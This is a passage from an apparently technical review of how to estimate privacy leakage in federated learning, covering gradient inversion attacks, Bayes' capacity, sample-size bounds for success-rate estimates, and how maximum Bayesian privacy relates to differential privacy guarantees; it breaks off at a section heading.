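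These failures are informative because Valadi and colleagues also strengthened the attack. Clients often share stored averages that combine 90 percent old values with 10 percent values from the current batch. Earlier attacks used these averages directly, but the researchers solved for the current batch's exact values. They also designed a test of why an attack fails, which measures the gradient mismatch along a straight line from an uninformed image to the real one and checks whether each step toward the real image reduces the mismatch more than random steps of the same size. This helps distinguish a gradient that contains too little information from a search that fails to find the image even though the information is there. A tester who only counts successes can't tell these cases apart, and so can't know whether a low success rate is evidence of privacy.

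Their conclusion excludes attackers who have learned what the client's images generally look like. Badiya and colleagues gave the attacker this knowledge through a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images from a similar but separate collection. They studied low-rank adaptation, in which clients adjust only a small set of added parameters and so send less information. The generator alone did not prevent jumbled reconstructions, so they had the server prescribe extra trainable parameters that encode each patch's position, which added this information to the clients' gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 10.14 decibels, about a tenfold reduction in squared error. Their main tests used one image at a time, but they report that the gains persist in larger batches.

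The two studies are compatible, because the successful attacker had a generator and could choose the model's design. But a gain of 10 decibels could raise a success rate from 0 to 1.

Gradient inversion may also recover more from a barely trained model than from a finished one, which is the opposite of what the assumption about w* requires. With the usual classification loss, a record's gradient shrinks as the model's error on it shrinks. If the model gives one record's correct label a probability of 99.9 percent and another's 50 percent, the output error is about 500 times larger for the second record, which will tend to dominate the average gradient.

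If a modern model resists the attack completely, every count is zero and ξ̂ is infinite, the value for the worst possible privacy, even though the attack failed. A tester who ignored the zeros and looked only at successful reconstructions could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the gradient is safe.

Such conclusions can affect whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information in the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. The model was trained on tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues caution that their own results for images may not apply to tabular data.

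### Bayes' capacity

An alternative is to calculate the leak from the release procedure itself, without running any attack. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*, do this with a quantity from information theory. For each possible release w, take the record that makes w most probable, and write down that probability. Bayes' capacity is the sum over all releases:

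C = Σ max f(w|d),

where the maximum is over records d and the sum is over releases w. If the release reveals nothing, C = 1. If it always identifies one of N records, C = N.

In the one-bit survey, C = 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. The response raises the chance that an attacker's best guess is right from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 1.5. For any prior and any goal, such as guessing within three tries or producing a similar enough image, the release can multiply the attacker's expected success by at most C. An attacker who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a recognizable image could therefore reach at most 1.5 in 1,000, averaged over releases.

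The logarithm of Bayes' capacity, ln C, is at most ξ. Since f(w|d) equals f(w) times the ratio of posterior to prior, C is the average, over releases, of the largest such ratio for any record, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. The gap between ln C and ξ can be large, because C ignores decreases in probability and gives little weight to rare releases. When people answer the survey truthfully 99 percent of the time, ln C is 0.68 and ξ is 3.91.

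The calculation requires f(w|d), which is available when the client adds a known amount of noise. Biswas and colleagues derive a formula for C under a common method that limits the length of each gradient and adds Gaussian noise. The formula depends on the noise level, the length limit and the size of the network, but not on the client's data. As printed, it omits a factor of one half that appears in the proof. For a single number between −1 and 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, the printed formula gives 2.80, while direct calculation gives C = 1 + 2/√(2π) ≈ 1.80. The error can at most double C, which adds no more than 0.69 to its logarithm.

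They then compared Gaussian noise with noise that changes only the gradient's direction, by attacking a network of 13,700 parameters trained on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. At the same ε, the two kinds of noise gave different reconstruction errors, but at the same Bayes' capacity the errors were similar. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) also reports experiments in which Bayes' capacity tracked reconstruction better than (ε, δ)-differential privacy did. Biswas and colleagues warn that a procedure with a lower capacity could still allow more accurate reconstructions by some measure of similarity.

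### Who chooses the prior?

Bayes' capacity doesn't require a prior, but ξ̂ does, and the tester chooses that prior. Suppose S = 1 and an attack recovers a record 60 percent of the time. The log-ratio is 1.79 with a prior of one in ten and 13.3 with a prior of one in a million. A client that wants a low estimate can therefore choose a high prior, which assumes that the attacker already considered its records likely.

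A true posterior is harder to manipulate because it changes with the prior. In the disease survey, suppose only one person in 1,000 has the disease. A yes response raises the probability of disease from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent, a log-ratio of 1.10. However rare the disease is, that response cannot raise its probability more than threefold. If the tester instead treated 3/4 as a fixed success rate and divided it by the prior, the ratio would be 750 and the log-ratio 6.62.

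The prior affects the true ratio f(w|d)/f(w) only through f(w), which is an average over records. If two priors differ by at most a factor of e^a on every record, the true log-ratios differ by at most a. A rough prior is therefore tolerable when the posterior is exact. Zhang, Fei and Chen assume a uniform prior when they relate ξ to local differential privacy, and acknowledge that relying on priors limits their results.

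An attacker with a generator creates a further mismatch, because the generator provides information about what faces or cars look like before the attacker sees any gradient. Some of the attack's success comes from this prior knowledge. Dividing by a uniform prior of 1/N does not remove that contribution, so the tester would attribute it to the release. Valadi and colleagues address a similar problem by starting their attack from guesses of known quality, which shows how much prior knowledge could contribute.

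A tester could also measure the prior instead of assuming it, by running the same attack with a gradient from unrelated records and counting how often the result still passes the similarity threshold for the target. Dividing the success rate with the relevant gradient by this baseline would show how much that gradient helps the attacker when the generator and threshold stay the same. This would be a ratio of success rates for one attack, not a ratio of posterior to prior, but both rates would refer to the same event.

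## How many runs does a reliable estimate need?

Even if success rates were posteriors, a tester could only estimate them from a finite number of attempts. The number needed depends mainly on the record that the attack recovers least often. Estimating that record's success rate to within 10 percent takes thousands of attempts if the attack recovers it once in ten attempts, and tens of millions if the attack recovers it once in 50,000.

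### The Chernoff bound

If the attack recovers a record with probability κ, then T independent attempts produce Tκ recoveries on average. The estimate κ̂ is the actual number of recoveries divided by T. Zhang, Kang and colleagues limit its error with a Chernoff bound, a standard result about repeated independent trials. For one record and any β between 0 and 1, κ̂ lies within a fraction β of κ with probability at least

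1 − 2 exp(−β²Tκ/3).

Let δ be the probability that κ̂ falls outside this range. (It is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy.) Solving for T gives

T = 3 ln(2/δ) / (β²κ).

For a 10 percent margin and 95 percent confidence, this is about 1,107/κ. In other words, the tester needs enough attempts to expect about 1,107 recoveries. The Chernoff bound is cautious, and the usual bell-curve approximation gives smaller numbers:

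| Success rate κ | Attempts by the Chernoff bound | Attempts by the bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.005 | 221,000 | 76,000 |
| 1/50,000 | 55 million | 19 million |

The last row matters for anyone who wants to show that a release is private. With a uniform prior over 50,000 records, a success rate of 1/50,000 gives a log-ratio of zero, so confirming that one record does not leak takes 55 million attempts. At one second per attempt, this would take about 21 months.

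The log-ratio is ln κ̂ minus the logarithm of the prior. An exact prior adds no error, so the error in the log-ratio lies between ln(1 − β) and ln(1 + β). For β = 0.1 these limits are −0.11 and 0.10, so a small relative error carries over almost unchanged. For β = 0.5 they are −0.69 and 0.41, and as β approaches 1 the lower limit falls to minus infinity. Undercounting recoveries therefore shifts the log-ratio more than overcounting them by the same proportion.

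The errors are large with the 200 attempts used in the earlier ten-record example. The attack recovered the record that set ξ̂ = 3.00 once. At 95 percent confidence, one recovery in 200 attempts is compatible with any success rate from 0.00013 to 0.0275. With the prior of 0.1, the log-ratio could be anywhere from −6.7 to −1.3.

### The published error rate for ξ

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the Chernoff bound in their 2025 paper to limit the error of ξ̂ itself. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

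c × √( ln(2/δ) / T ),

where c is a constant. Quadrupling the number of attempts would then halve the error, whatever the dataset.

They first solve the Chernoff bound for β, which gives √(3 ln(2/δ)/(Tκ)). For large T, this is roughly the error in the logarithm. The error of a maximum cannot exceed the largest error among the records, which occurs at the smallest success rate, so they substitute κ_min for κ. They then treat κ_min as a constant for a given dataset and model and absorb it into c.

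The constant c is √(3/κ_min), which is 5.5 when κ_min is 0.1 and 387 when κ_min is 1/50,000. With 10,000 attempts and 95 percent confidence, the error limit is 0.11 in the first case and 7.4 in the second. An error of 7.4 in the log-ratio means the ratio itself is off by a factor of about 1,700, and the Chernoff bound does not apply there because β would exceed 1. The tester also does not know κ_min in advance, because it is one of the rates the experiment is supposed to measure, and the hardest to measure. If the attack can never recover some record, κ_min is zero and no finite c exists.

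The derivation also applies a guarantee for one record to a maximum over all of them. Suppose each of 1,000 estimates has a 5 percent chance of falling outside its margin. On average 50 of them will, and the maximum may well pick one of these. The remedy is a union bound: the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Allowing each of N records a failure probability of δ/N gives

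T = 3 ln(2N/δ) / (β²κ_min).

For a 10 percent margin and 95 percent confidence over all records together, the requirements are:

| Records N | Expected recoveries of the rarest record | Attempts if κ_min = 0.1 | Attempts if κ_min = 1/50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,107 | 11,000 | 55 million |
| 1,000 | 3,179 | 32,000 | 159 million |
| 50,000 | 4,353 | 44,000 | 218 million |

Because N appears inside a logarithm, covering 50,000 records instead of one only quadruples the number of attempts. The small success rates increase it far more. The union bound holds even when the estimates depend on one another, which is useful because all the records in a batch share the same attempts.

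The original lemma, by Zhang, Kang and colleagues, included this correction by subtracting the sum of all the records' failure probabilities. Zhang, Fei and Chen restated the lemma in 2024 without the sum, so their version applies only to a single record. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from this single-record version and then took the maximum without changing δ.

### Records that the attack never recovers

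The zero counts that make ξ̂ infinite can arise by chance. A record with a success rate of 0.005 has a 37 percent chance of going unrecovered in 200 attempts. If 50,000 records each have a success rate of 1/50,000, the tester needs about 690,000 attempts on each to be 95 percent sure of recovering every record at least once. With fewer attempts, even a finite estimate is doubtful. Unless the attack is certain to succeed, a zero count is always possible, so the average of ξ̂ over repeated experiments is infinite for every T.

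Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, face the same problem when they estimate ε from counts. They prove an error bound for the logarithm of a count, assuming the count is not zero, and separately bound the probability of a zero, which Zhang's group does not do.

A common fix is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. For example, a tester could add half a recovery and one attempt, so that the estimate after T attempts becomes (recoveries + 0.5)/(T + 1). If the prior is 0.1 and the attack never recovers a record, that record's log-ratio is −3.7 after 200 attempts, −6.0 after 2,000 and −8.3 after 20,000. The result is finite, but it depends on the number of attempts. It also depends on the amount added. Adding one recovery and two attempts instead changes the first value to −3.0.

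Another option is to take the maximum over increases in probability only. Zero counts then have no effect, and in the ten-record example the result falls from 3.00 to 1.79. This also reduces the number of attempts needed, because the estimate depends on records that the attack recovers often. But it estimates the one-sided "max-lift" rather than ξ, so it ignores decreases in probability.

The most informative option is to report an interval. If an attack never succeeds in T attempts, its success rate is below about 3/T with 95 percent confidence. After 200 failures, this upper limit is 0.015. With a prior of 0.1, the record's log-ratio is then at most −1.9, with no lower limit. With a prior of 1/50,000 and batches of one record, the same limit is about 740 times the prior, so the tester cannot tell from 200 failures whether the record became more or less probable. Establishing a decrease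 would take about 150,000 failures in a row. For 1,000 records at once, the union bound raises the limit from 3/T to 9.9/T. Privacy audits also use such intervals.

### Why the maximum comes out too high

Suppose a client has 1,000 records, each with a prior of 0.001, and the attack does no better than guessing, so each success rate is also 0.001 and every true log-ratio is zero. The tester makes 100,000 attempts on each record and expects 100 recoveries of each. A count typically differs from 100 by about 10, but among 1,000 records the lowest count will be around 69 and the highest around 134. Their log-ratios are −0.37 and 0.29, so the tester reports ξ̂ ≈ 0.37 even though the release leaks nothing.

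The maximum selects whichever record had the most unusual luck. More attempts shrink this bias, but only slowly:

| Attempts per record | Expected recoveries | Typical ξ̂ when the true value is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.6 or more |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.03 |

In the first row, there is also a 4 percent chance that some record is never recovered, which makes ξ̂ infinite.

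This example also shows why the union bound is necessary. With 100 expected recoveries, the Chernoff bound for a single record limits the error to 33 percent with 95 percent confidence. Among 1,000 such records, at least one has an error above that limit nearly 60 percent of the time. The union bound widens the margin to 56 percent, so that it holds for all 1,000 records at once with the same confidence.

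The bias matters most when the true leak is small. If one record has a true log-ratio of 2 and the attack recovers it often, random variation among the other 999 records will rarely exceed it. But if a client's release is well protected, the estimate would be mostly noise, and the client could wrongly conclude that the protection had failed.

A tester can remove most of the bias by splitting the attempts in two, using the first half to find the record with the largest absolute log-ratio and the second half to measure that record again. In the example, the new count would again be close to its expected value, so the log-ratio would be close to zero. However, the tester may pick the wrong record from the first half, and the estimate from the second half would then understate the maximum.

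### Variation between models

So far, all the attempts have been on one model. The lemma of Zhang, Kang and colleagues defines κ as the attacker's posterior averaged over all the models that training could produce. It applies to w* only because they assume that training always ends there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues drop the average and define κ at w* from the start. The formula looks the same in both papers, but the average and the single value are different quantities whenever training can produce more than one model.

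If the success rate varies between models, attempts on the same model are not independent draws from the average. Suppose the tester trains M models and makes T attempts on each. The variance of the averaged estimate is then

V_between / M + V_within / (M × T).

Here V_between is the variance of the true success rate across models. V_within is the variance of a single attempt on a given model, averaged over models. Making more attempts on the same models shrinks only the second term.

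For example, suppose the attack recovers a record 20 percent of the time on half of all models and never on the other half. The average success rate is 0.1, V_between is 0.01 and V_within is 0.08. A tester with a budget of 10,000 attempts could divide them in several ways:

| Models M | Attempts per model T | Standard error | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 32% |
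| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 3% |

Treating all 10,000 attempts as independent would give an error of 3 percent in every row. With ten models, this would understate the error about tenfold. The tester can avoid this by computing one success rate per model, then dividing the standard deviation of those M rates by √M. The result includes both kinds of variation.

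Training more models also takes less compute than it sounds. In the earlier example, training a model took 1,000 steps, while attacking each of the client's 100 batches once took 30,000. A tester who wants the average should therefore attack each new model only once. Results can also vary with the other records in the batch, since a record may be easier to recover alongside some records than others. Varying the batch as well as the model would account for this, but the published procedure uses the same batch throughout.

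However, averaging does not help with ξ and can even hide the leak. If the prior in this example is 0.1, the average success rate is also 0.1, which gives a log-ratio of zero. But half the models double the record's probability to 0.2, a log-ratio of 0.69, and the other half reduce it to zero, a log-ratio of minus infinity.

To estimate the maximum leakage over models, the tester has to train at least one of the models that leak badly. If one model in 1,000 does, the tester needs about 3,000 training runs for a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. Even if all 3,000 models look safe, a worse one might still occur once in a million runs.

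### What no estimator can guarantee

*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that no finite number of runs is enough to verify a claimed ε for pure differential privacy without knowing how the procedure works. Rare outputs make verification impossible for any general method, even one that can run the procedure on any dataset and has to be right only two times in three.

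Their proof compares two procedures that almost always give the same common output but occasionally give a rare one. With one choice of numbers, the rare output has these probabilities:

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 |
| Procedure B | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 485 million | 9 |

Procedure A satisfies ε = 1 and procedure B is far from satisfying it, but a checker who runs each 1,000 times will probably see only the common output. More runs would distinguish these two procedures, but one can always make the rare output rarer.

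The same example applies to maximum Bayesian privacy, ξ. If the attacker considers the two datasets equally probable, ξ is 0.62 for procedure A and 8.3 for procedure B. So without further assumptions, no number of training runs can guarantee an accurate estimate of ξ.

Gorla and colleagues prove a similar result for estimating ε rather than checking a claimed value. Every estimator that eventually stops fails to reach the required precision and confidence on some procedure, even when both requirements are very low and the stopping point can depend on the results so far. Their proof needs only two inputs and two outputs, and it covers both local and ordinary differential privacy.

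Estimation becomes possible if no output is too rare. Gilbert and McMillan consider a checker who also receives a possibly false description of the output probabilities. Let p be the smallest probability of any output, n the number of possible outputs and α the tolerated error in ε. Up to constant factors, the checker needs at least 1/(pα²) runs per dataset, and ln(n)/(p²α²) runs are enough. For ten outputs, p = 0.01 and α = 0.1, these bounds are 10,000 and 2.3 million runs.

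The required number of runs is impractically large for trained models. The small network that Biswas and colleagues attacked has 13,700 parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these parameters have 2 to the power 438,400 possible settings, and p cannot exceed one divided by that number. The Chernoff bound has a similar weakness, because the number of attempts grows as κ_min shrinks. Treating κ_min as a constant assumes that no success rate is too small, without specifying a minimum.

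Relaxing the privacy definition to (ε, δ)-differential privacy helps only partly. A finite number of runs is then enough, because the definition allows rare bad outputs. But without a description of the procedure, the number of runs needed grows almost in proportion to n and with the inverse square of the tolerated error in δ. Gilbert and McMillan note that δ is typically about 10⁻⁸, and matching that precision would take at least on the order of 10¹⁶ runs.

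Gorla and colleagues assume smoothness instead. The output is a single number in a fixed interval, and its probability density cannot change faster than a known rate C (a Lipschitz condition). For an interval of length 1, they require C to be less than 2. The density then stays above 1 − C/2 everywhere, so outputs are not too rare to sample in any part of the interval. Their estimator divides the interval into bins, counts how many outputs fall into each bin under two different inputs, and reports the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two counts for the same bin.

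For C = 1, a precision of 0.1 and 90 percent confidence, their formula requires 120 bins and about 30 million samples for each input. In an experiment with Laplace noise, they reached the desired confidence with about 1/400 of the samples the theory requires. These samples cover only one pair of inputs, so to cover all pairs they divide the inputs into buckets and compare the midpoints. For Laplace noise with ε = 1 and the same precision, this takes about 450 buckets, which gives about 100,000 pairs of midpoints.

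The smoothness condition also limits how large a leak the method can measure. With C = 1, the density always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so ε cannot exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10. In the paper's examples, Laplace noise meets the condition at ε = 1.00 but not at 1.25, and Gaussian noise meets it at 1.39 but not at 2.00. The guarantee therefore covers only procedures that are fairly private and excludes the severe leaks a tester would most want to find.

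A tester also has to know that the condition holds. Gorla and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could claim that its procedure is smooth and hide a leak in a narrow spike. They propose checking whether neighbouring bins have similar counts, which exposes some false claims but not those close to the truth.

An unprotected gradient doesn't meet the condition, because it is fixed for a given model and batch and so has no density. Adding noise would give it a smooth density, but a histogram of even ten parameters with 120 bins each has about 6 × 10²⁰ cells, far more than anyone could fill with samples. However, a client who adds the noise knows its distribution and can use it to calculate a limit on the leak without sampling.

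## How does the estimate relate to a differential privacy guarantee?

A differential privacy guarantee is a proof about a release procedure, whereas ξ̂ comes from counting successful attacks. A client with a proven ε can calculate a limit on ξ. A known ξ would also limit ε, but ξ̂ can be larger or smaller than ξ, so a client with only the estimate cannot calculate an ε.

### Local differential privacy

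Suppose a procedure satisfies local differential privacy at level ε. For any release w and any two candidates d and d′, f(w|d) is then at most e^ε times f(w|d′). The ratio of posterior to prior compares f(w|d) with f(w), which is an average of f(w|d′) over all candidates, weighted by the prior. Every term in that average lies between e^−ε and e^ε times f(w|d), so the average does too. Therefore

e^−ε ≤ f(w|d)/f(w) ≤ e^ε,

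which means that ξ ≤ ε. The argument works for any weights, and so for any prior. Zhang, Fei and Chen prove the result only for a uniform prior, but they did not need that assumption.

For the other direction, divide the ratio for one candidate by the ratio for another:

f(w|d)/f(w|d′) = [f(w|d)/f(w)] / [f(w|d′)/f(w)] ≤ e^ξ/e^−ξ = e^2ξ.

A procedure with maximum Bayesian privacy ξ therefore satisfies local differential privacy at 2ξ, provided the prior gives every candidate a positive probability. If the prior f(d) is zero for a candidate d, the posterior is also zero, so the ratio of posterior to prior is 0/0 and ξ does not measure how d affects the release. For example, a client that computes ξ over its own 50,000 photographs gets no guarantee for a photograph outside that collection.

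The one-bit survey is consistent with both results, since ξ = 0.69 and ε = ln 3 = 1.10, which lies between ξ and 2ξ = 1.39. A survey with three possible answers can reach the upper end. If people give their true answer with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6, then under a uniform prior a response doubles the probability of one answer and halves the probability of each of the others, so ξ is again 0.69. But the likelihoods 2/3 and 1/6 have a ratio of 4, so ε = ln 4 = 1.39. The factor of 2 therefore cannot be reduced in general.

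If the prior is known, the first result can be sharper. Let p be the prior of d. In the average f(w), d itself has weight p and all the other candidates together have weight 1 − p, so

p + (1 − p)e^−ε ≤ f(w)/f(w|d) ≤ p + (1 − p)e^ε.

The rarest candidate has the widest limits. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy*, list these conversions. For ε = ln 3 they give:

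| Prior of the rarest candidate | Largest increase in log-ratio | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 1/10 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The first two rows match the exact values for the one-bit survey and the disease survey. As the rarest candidate becomes rarer, ξ approaches ε. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues also prove that a procedure satisfies local differential privacy at ε exactly when no log-ratio falls below −ε under any prior that gives every candidate a positive probability. An older result establishes the same equivalence for log-ratios that rise above ε. So ε is the value of ξ for the worst possible prior.

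### Ordinary differential privacy and independent records

Ordinary differential privacy limits the effect of one record while all the others stay fixed. An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to average over them. If the records are independent, the weights in that average don't depend on the value of the one record. The inequality f(w|d) ≤ e^ε f(w|d′) then still holds after averaging, and the earlier proof applies. Pure ε-differential privacy therefore keeps the log-ratio for each record between −ε and ε.

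*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) also states the converse. If, for every choice of independent distributions for the records, no release can raise any single record's log-ratio above ε, then the procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy.

For a particular data distribution, the leakage can be well below ε. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues consider adding Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with distance from zero, to a published average. If the records are independent and uniform over an interval, and the noise gives ε = 1, no release can lower the log-ratio of a record by more than ln(e − 1) = 0.54.

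### Correlated records

Suppose the ten members of a household always share the same infection status. A health agency publishes the number infected in the household, with enough Laplace noise for ε = 0.5 per person. Changing one person's status alone changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5. But if one member is infected, all ten are, so the true count is 10 instead of 0 and the factor can reach e^5, or about 148.

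If an attacker initially gives a member a 50 percent chance of being infected, a published number of zero or below lowers that probability to 0.7 percent, a log-ratio of −4.31. The log-ratio approaches −5 as the initial probability shrinks, so the limit for each person is ten times the ε that the agency proved.

The correlation need not be perfect. Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund study a dataset in which, with some fixed probability, all the other records match the first, and otherwise they form one of the remaining combinations at random. They prove that as the dataset grows, the leakage about the first record can come arbitrarily close to that of publishing the record itself, however small ε is. For example, suppose there are 101 yes-or-no records, ε = 0.1, the first record is "no" with probability 0.1, and the others all match it with probability 0.5. If the share of yes answers is zero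 or less after noise is added, the probability that the first record is "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.94. When the first record is "no", such an output occurs about a quarter of the time.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that its guarantee never covered this. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. An insurer that reads it may raise premiums for all smokers, including those who did not take part. A smoker could not have prevented this harm by withholding their data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also note that no procedure can publish useful information and keep posteriors close to priors for every prior.

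They therefore compare two posteriors instead of a posterior and a prior. One is what the attacker believes after the real release, and the other is what the attacker would believe if the procedure had replaced one person's record with a default value. Under pure ε-differential privacy, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most e^ε − 1, for any prior and any correlations. For ε = 0.1, that is about 10.5 percentage points.

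Replacing one person's record in the household with "not infected" would leave nine informative records. After an output of zero, the attacker would then be 98.9 percent sure that the household was healthy, compared with 99.3 percent using all ten records. Each person's participation barely changes what the attacker learns, even though the attacker can infer that person's infection status with near certainty.

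The reply is convincing for the smoking study, where the finding is about smokers in general. It is weaker for the household, whose members may reasonably want their shared status kept private. It fails if the ten records are copies of one person's photograph, because removing one copy does not remove the person. The guarantee should then cover all of a person's records together. ξ does not separate these cases, because it measures every change in belief about d, whatever the cause.

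### Gaussian noise makes ξ infinite

The usual method of private training limits the length of each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. This gives useful privacy guarantees but makes ξ infinite.

Suppose the secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the release is the secret plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The likelihood of an output w under 1, divided by its likelihood under 0, is e^(w − 1/2). The log-ratio for the value 0 is therefore

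ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(w − 1/2)),

which decreases without limit as w grows:

| Output w | Log-ratio for the value 0 | Chance of an output at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.01 | 1 in 11 |
| 4 | −2.84 | 1 in 1,450 |
| 6 | −4.81 | 1 in 7 million |
| 10 | −8.81 | 1 in 18 billion billion |

More noise slows the decrease in the log-ratio but doesn't stop it. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues prove this for any mean-zero secret that ranges from −A to A. With noise of standard deviation σ, an output w lowers some candidate's log-ratio by at least A|w|/σ².

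If a tester repeated this release many times, calculated every log-ratio exactly and reported the largest absolute value, the result would be about 2.9 after a thousand releases, 4.6 after a million and 5.8 after a billion. It would depend as much on the number of releases as on the release itself. A finite ξ̂ for a model trained with Gaussian noise therefore does not measure the maximum, even if the attack is perfect.

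One can instead bound the probability of a large leak. For the same example, a general formula by Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues gives a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 for decreases of more than 4.5. This bound is conservative, since the exact threshold for that probability is about 2.9.

Other kinds of randomness can also keep ξ finite, such as Laplace noise added to a single bounded number. In *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, Zhou and Liu (2026) study drawing one set of model parameters at random from a Bayesian posterior (the distribution of plausible parameters given the training data), with no added noise. If replacing one record changes the log-likelihood of the data by an amount between a and b, whatever the parameters, the draw satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = b − a. For example, ε is at most 4.39 if every model under consideration gives every record a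 probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A neural network can give a record a probability very close to zero, so this condition often fails. Stochastic gradient descent also does not in general draw from that posterior.

### What δ repairs

The relaxed guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows extreme outputs if they are rare enough. Releasing 0 or 1 with unit noise satisfies it for ε = 3 with δ = 0.0015, and for ε = 5 with δ of about 6 in 10 million. ξ is still infinite, but the guarantee no longer depends on extremely unlikely outputs.

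δ includes only the part of an output's probability that exceeds e^ε times its probability under the other value of the secret, so it differs from the probability that the pure guarantee fails. In this example, when the secret is 1, the likelihood ratio exceeds e^3 with probability 0.0062, which is four times δ.

Allowing a slightly larger ratio fixes this. Let B be the set of outputs that are more than e^(ε + a) times as likely under d as under d′, where a is a small positive number. By the definition, the probability of B under d is at most e^ε times its probability under d′, plus δ. The first of these terms is less than e^−a times the probability of B under d, so

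probability of B under d ≤ δ / (1 − e^−a).

For δ = 10⁻⁷ and a = 0.0001, this is 0.1 percent.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies the relaxed guarantee to a workplace survey. Employees say whether they feel supported by their manager, who sees only noisy totals. The manager already knows every other answer and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one employee answered no. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the manager's belief would always stay between about 47.5 and 52.5 percent. With δ = 10⁻⁷, Kazan and colleagues show that it stays in that range with at least 99 percent probability.

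The protection that the relaxed definition gives depends heavily on δ. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes their record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it always exposes somebody. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the relaxed guarantee is meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n. For 50,000 people and ε = 0.5, this threshold is 5 in a million.

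A single pair of ε and δ also doesn't show how the risk varies. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a curve for the 2020 US Census redistricting data that shows, for each ε, the probability that the attacker's belief changes by more than a factor of e^ε. The release's noise level corresponds to ρ = 2.63 in a variant of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise. For continuous Gaussian noise at that level, the worst-case log-likelihood ratio has a mean of 2.63 and a standard deviation of 2.29. It exceeds 10 about once in 1,500 releases and has no upper limit, so the curve has no endpoint that would give a finite ξ.

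### Limits on the attacker's posterior

A ratio means little to a person deciding whether to share their data, but one can convert it into a probability. Under pure ε-differential privacy, if the attacker knows the other records or the records are independent, a prior of p can rise to at most

p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

| ε | Prior of 50% | Prior of 1% | Prior of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.00011% |
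| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.00027% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% | 0.0020% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 0.30% |

With ε = 8, an attacker can become almost certain of the answer to a yes-or-no question, but has at most a 0.3 percent chance of identifying a secret they initially had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. A weak guarantee can therefore still protect a long password or a photograph. Kazan and colleagues also limit the difference between an attacker's prior and posterior probability that someone's record is in the dataset. For ε = 1, this probability can change by at most 24.5 percentage points, whatever the prior.

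*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) builds a privacy definition around such limits. In its example, a trading company trains a code-completion model on its own files, some of which contain trade secrets. The company gives each secret a prior, which is the highest chance an attacker could have of guessing it before seeing the model, and a limit on the attacker's chance of reconstructing it from the model. Unlike differential privacy, the definition does not require hiding that a secret exists, and it allows different limits for different secrets.

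The limit comes from a "blow-up function". If an attack would succeed with probability p on a release unrelated to the secret, this function gives the highest probability with which it could succeed on the real release. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the secrets' noiseless releases lie at most 1 apart. Then the limit is 9.2 percent when p is 1 percent, and 0.0087 percent when p is one in a million. These limits are finite even though ξ is infinite, because they apply to the attacker's average success over all releases.

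For a single number between 0 and 1 with the same noise, Bayes' capacity gives a smaller limit, 1.4 in a million. But this limit grows with the size of the network, whereas the blow-up limit depends only on how far apart the noiseless releases are.

Ganesh and colleagues found that, for long training runs, computing the blow-up function could be so numerically unstable that the resulting limits were too high to be useful. They also prove a limit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average log-likelihood ratio between two possible releases. This limit is more stable but can be much looser, and for rare secrets the choice of calculation can matter more than the choice of noise. In the same Gaussian example, it is 22 percent for the 1 percent prior and about 5 percent for the one-in-a-million prior, the latter nearly 600 times the blow-up limit.

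They also limit how often each secret appears in the training data. This reduced the noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5 percent compared with private training on the unprocessed dataset.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

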